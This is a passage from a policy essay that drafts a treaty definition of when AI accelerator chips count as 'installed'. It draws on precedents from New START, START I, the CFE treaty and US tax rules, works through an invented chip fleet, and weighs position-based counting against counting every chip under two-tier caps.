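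Other parts of the tax rules are easier to borrow. A factory building is normally in service once it is complete, even if the machines it will house are not yet in service. Similarly, an empty position could count toward a limit on positions before any chip arrives. For the investment credit, equipment was in service from the year it became ready or the year its owner's depreciation period began, whichever was earlier. A treaty could also use the owner's accounts this way, because a company that has told its tax office a rack is in service would find it hard to tell inspectors that it isn't.

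Readiness works better as a reason for an exception than as the main rule, because the treaty can attach a number of days to an exception.

### A draft definition

A rule on New START's pattern begins with a broad physical test and then lists exceptions. For chips, it might read:

1. An AI accelerator is installed if it occupies a position, whether or not it is switched on, connected or in working order.
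2. A position is a place intended or used to hold an accelerator and supply it with electricity. Each party must declare all its positions.
3. An accelerator in a position is not installed while its owner has shown that inspectors' seals keep it from drawing power, or that the position lacks electricity or cooling that the owner could not supply within 60 days.
4. An accelerator under test at a declared factory is not installed, within the limit agreed for that factory.
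5. An accelerator that leaves its position still counts as installed until another takes its place, or until inspectors confirm that it is in declared storage, in another declared position or destroyed.

The rule uses "occupies" in the same way that New START's definition of a deployed launcher uses "contains". It adds "whether or not" because an owner near its cap would argue that a rack without cables was not really installed. New START did not need similar wording, since nobody was likely to argue that a missile with a fault had left its silo.

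The phrase "intended or used" comes from New START's definition of a launcher. "Used" covers a storeroom where someone has plugged in a rack, and "intended" covers a finished data hall that is still empty. Both words would still apply if rack designs changed. Because intent is hard to prove, an annex could list physical signs of a position, such as a numbered floor space with a high-capacity power feed and coolant pipes. The definition would also cover a single GPU in an office computer, so the parties would have to exempt very small sites, perhaps those below the 16 H100-equivalents that define a cluster in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

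The definition also needs a date from which a new position counts. START I set such a date for silos, according to the text in the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (1991). It counted a new silo as if it held a missile once builders had finished digging and pouring concrete, or 12 months after they began to dig, whichever came first. The 12-month limit prevented a country from keeping a silo out of the count by leaving it unfinished. Similarly, a position could start to count when its power and cooling are complete or 12 months after the first rack enters the hall, whichever comes first. After that, a rack could stay out of the count only if its owner proved that an exception applied.

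The word "while" makes the exceptions temporary. If someone breaks a seal or connects a new power line, the chip counts again from that moment, without any decision by the parties.

The fifth clause follows START I. The treaty's *START Treaty Definitions Annex* defined a deployed ICBM as one that a deployed launcher contains or "is considered to contain".

The draft gives this result for the invented fleet, assuming the factory's limit is at least 300 and nobody has yet replaced the trays under repair.

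| Group | Chips | Installed under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Full clusters | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Powered racks, no scale-out network | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unpowered racks in the data hall | 1,200 | 1,200, unless the owner proves an exception |
| Finished racks in a warehouse | 1,000 | 0 |
| Factory test floor | 300 | 0 |
| Trays under repair | 100 | 100, until inspectors confirm where they are |
| Loose chips | 400 | 0 |
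| Total | 10,000 | 8,300 |

### Who has to prove that a chip is out of use

At 8,300, the country is 800 over its cap, and under the draft the owner is responsible for lowering the count. The owner first shows inspectors that the broken trays are in declared storage, which removes 100 chips. It then shows that seven of the unpowered racks, with 504 chips, are in a part of the hall that is waiting four months for a transformer, which lowers the count to 7,696. Finally, it asks inspectors to seal three more racks, with 216 chips. That leaves 7,480 installed, 20 under the cap.

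The owner should have to prove these things because it has the wiring diagrams, the contracts with the power company and the keys to the building. If inspectors had to prove that a rack could run, they would have to search the site for every cable and generator that might supply it, and an owner who hid one would benefit.

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)*, a 1990 agreement between the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, offers a precedent. It counted all tanks, artillery and other listed weapons in its area, with seven exceptions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, a country could use an exception only in a way that matched its normal practices, and it had to explain unusually high numbers of exempt weapons. A chip treaty could treat exceptions the same way. For example, an owner that had always kept 2% of its chips out of service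 would have to explain a sudden claim of 10%.

An intact seal is evidence that the rack has not run since the inspectors' last visit. But if the country quits the treaty, its technicians can cut the seal and start the rack within minutes, whereas a missing transformer would delay them. It therefore makes sense to limit the number of chips that an owner can seal in place, perhaps to 5% of the cap (375 chips in this case), and to require the owner to move any others to a warehouse.

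The exception for missing power also has to be narrow. An owner should not qualify merely because other chips are using all the site's electricity, since the owner could lower the power of every chip and run them all. The owner should have to show that the position itself has no power feed or no coolant line, and that the missing equipment is not already on site. Generators and fuel cells that the owner could bring in within, for example, 60 days would count as supply. This limit should be well above the few days it can take to move and start a rack, but the parties would need evidence on how quickly owners can extend an existing hall's power supply.

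This arrangement could be unfair if the inspectors were slow. A rival government could delay its visits to keep the country's count high. The treaty could give inspectors ten days to check a claim, after which the owner's evidence would stand until they came.

### Repairs, grace periods and reporting dates

Operators might ask for a repair period, such as 30 days during which a removed chip does not count. In a country with a million chips, if 1% are under repair at any time, 10,000 would be uncounted. A dishonest owner could permanently keep that many out of the count by removing a different 10,000 healthy chips each time the period ended. The draft allows no repair period, but the parties could set the cap 1% higher to account for chips under repair.

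START I also restricted where a missile could go after it left its launcher. A missile removed from a submarine had to be at a facility approved for non-deployed missiles or on its way to one. Repair shops for compute trays could also be declared sites, with a transit limit like New START's 30 days. The CFE treaty exempted weapons crossing its area on the way to somewhere else, but only for seven days.

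Old chips awaiting disposal also need an allowance. An operator that replaces 100 racks may have both the old and the new ones on site for a few weeks. The position count hardly changes, because each new rack goes where an old one stood, but the total number of chips rises. The CFE treaty dealt with the same problem for weapons through its decommissioning rules, which were meant to let a country modernise its forces when it was at or near its limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX*. The country could leave decommissioned weapons out of the count, up to 1% of its holdings or 250 items. A similar allowance for chips should apply only to racks that inspectors have sealed, because an old rack still works.

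A grace period for new racks would be easy to abuse. Suppose a rack did not count during its first 30 days in a hall. An owner with two halls could move racks between them every 29 days, and they would never count. To prevent this, the treaty would have to count the 30 days from when a chip first entered any position, even if it later moved. It would be simpler to count new racks at once and apply the grace period to the violation instead. A country that went over its cap by no more than 1% might have ten days to correct this, at most twice a year. In the invented country, that would excuse up to 75 extra chips.

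The last problem is that an owner could lower the count just for the day of the report by moving racks, although switching chips off would not lower it under the draft. Suppose the country has 8,200 installed chips and reports its number on June 30. On June 29 it moves ten racks, with 720 chips, to a warehouse, and on July 2 it moves them back. A count on June 30 gives 7,480. An average over the half-year to June 30 gives about 8,192, because the racks were away for only two of its 181 days. The highest count during the period is 8,200. Parties should report the highest count, with the short grace period to cover honest mistakes, and notify each other when racks move.

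Tax officials have long dealt with similar tricks. One example in the Code of Federal Regulations describes a partnership that leases aircraft. It buys one for $25,000 in January and four more for $250,000 in December. It starts with a single cheap aircraft to make its business year look 12 months long, so that it can claim a disproportionately large deduction for the December purchases. The regulation treats the business as having begun in December for those four aircraft, and allows one month's depreciation on them. A chip treaty could include a similar clause that lets the parties disregard any movement made mainly to change a reported count.

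### The case for counting every chip

Much of this drafting would be unnecessary if the treaty counted every chip. The fleet would count as 10,000 chips, and inspectors would never have to discuss seals, transformers or repair periods. The position rule already needs a full register of chips, so counting every chip in it would take hardly any extra work. A stored chip may also be only days from use if its owner has a free position for it.

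MIRI's plan largely follows this approach. According to the commentary that accompanies the treaty text for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the aim is to gather nearly all AI chips in monitored sites. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would then monitor what the chips do. The version by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Whether a rack has all its cables matters much less if inspectors can check every chip's work.

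The commentary acknowledges that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find, and that gathering the chips could take a while because the monitored sites may need more capacity to hold them. One option is to work in stages, starting with sites that have more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, then those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, though this would give states more opportunities to hide chips. Chips with secure built-in monitoring might eventually make gathering them unnecessary, but the commentary expects such chips to take another two to five years to develop.

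There is a strong case for counting every chip, installed or not, under a treaty that aims to halt the development of more powerful AI. Monitored sites would still need some form of the distinction because, under the commentary's proposal, inspectors would also verify that chips are off when they are not safe to use.

For a treaty that only caps working capacity, a single limit on all chips creates a different problem. Operators need some idle chips. They keep spares to avoid losing operating time, the reason the Internal Revenue Service gives in its example of replacement parts, and new chips spend weeks in transit from the factory. If the invented country had a single cap of 7,500 on all its chips, every spare would take the place of a chip that could be working. Raising the cap to 10,000 to make room for spares and deliveries would allow the country to put all 10,000 to work.

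A two-tier limit solves this by capping both installed chips and the total. The CFE treaty worked this way for ground weapons. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (2023) gives the limits for each of the two alliances:

| Weapon | Total limit | Limit in active units | Share that could be only in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 17.5% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 9% |
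| Artillery | 20,000 | 17,000 | 15% |

Weapons outside active units had to be in designated permanent storage sites. Combat aircraft had a single limit of 6,800, and attack helicopters had a single limit of 2,000. The negotiators used both methods, which suggests a chip treaty could also have a single limit for the chips that worry the parties most and two limits for the rest.

The gap between the two limits can be small for chips. Suppose the invented country has 7,500 installed chips and replaces a third of them each year. It receives 2,500 new chips a year, or about 205 in any 30 days. Spares at the 2% that Lenovo recommends add 150. If 1% of chips have broken and been replaced by spares, the broken ones add another 75. The total is about 7,930, so a limit of 8,000 would be enough. A growing fleet would need more room for deliveries, but a country at its cap can't expand its fleet.

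With limits of 7,500 installed and 8,000 in total, the country would have to sell, destroy or hand over 2,000 of its 10,000 chips. If it later quit the treaty, it could quickly add only 500 declared chips to those already installed, instead of 2,500. These limits would address most of the worry about stockpiles while letting operators repair their machines. The parties could also borrow from MIRI's plan and keep the stored chips in a few monitored warehouses, much as spare tanks were kept in designated storage under the CFE treaty.
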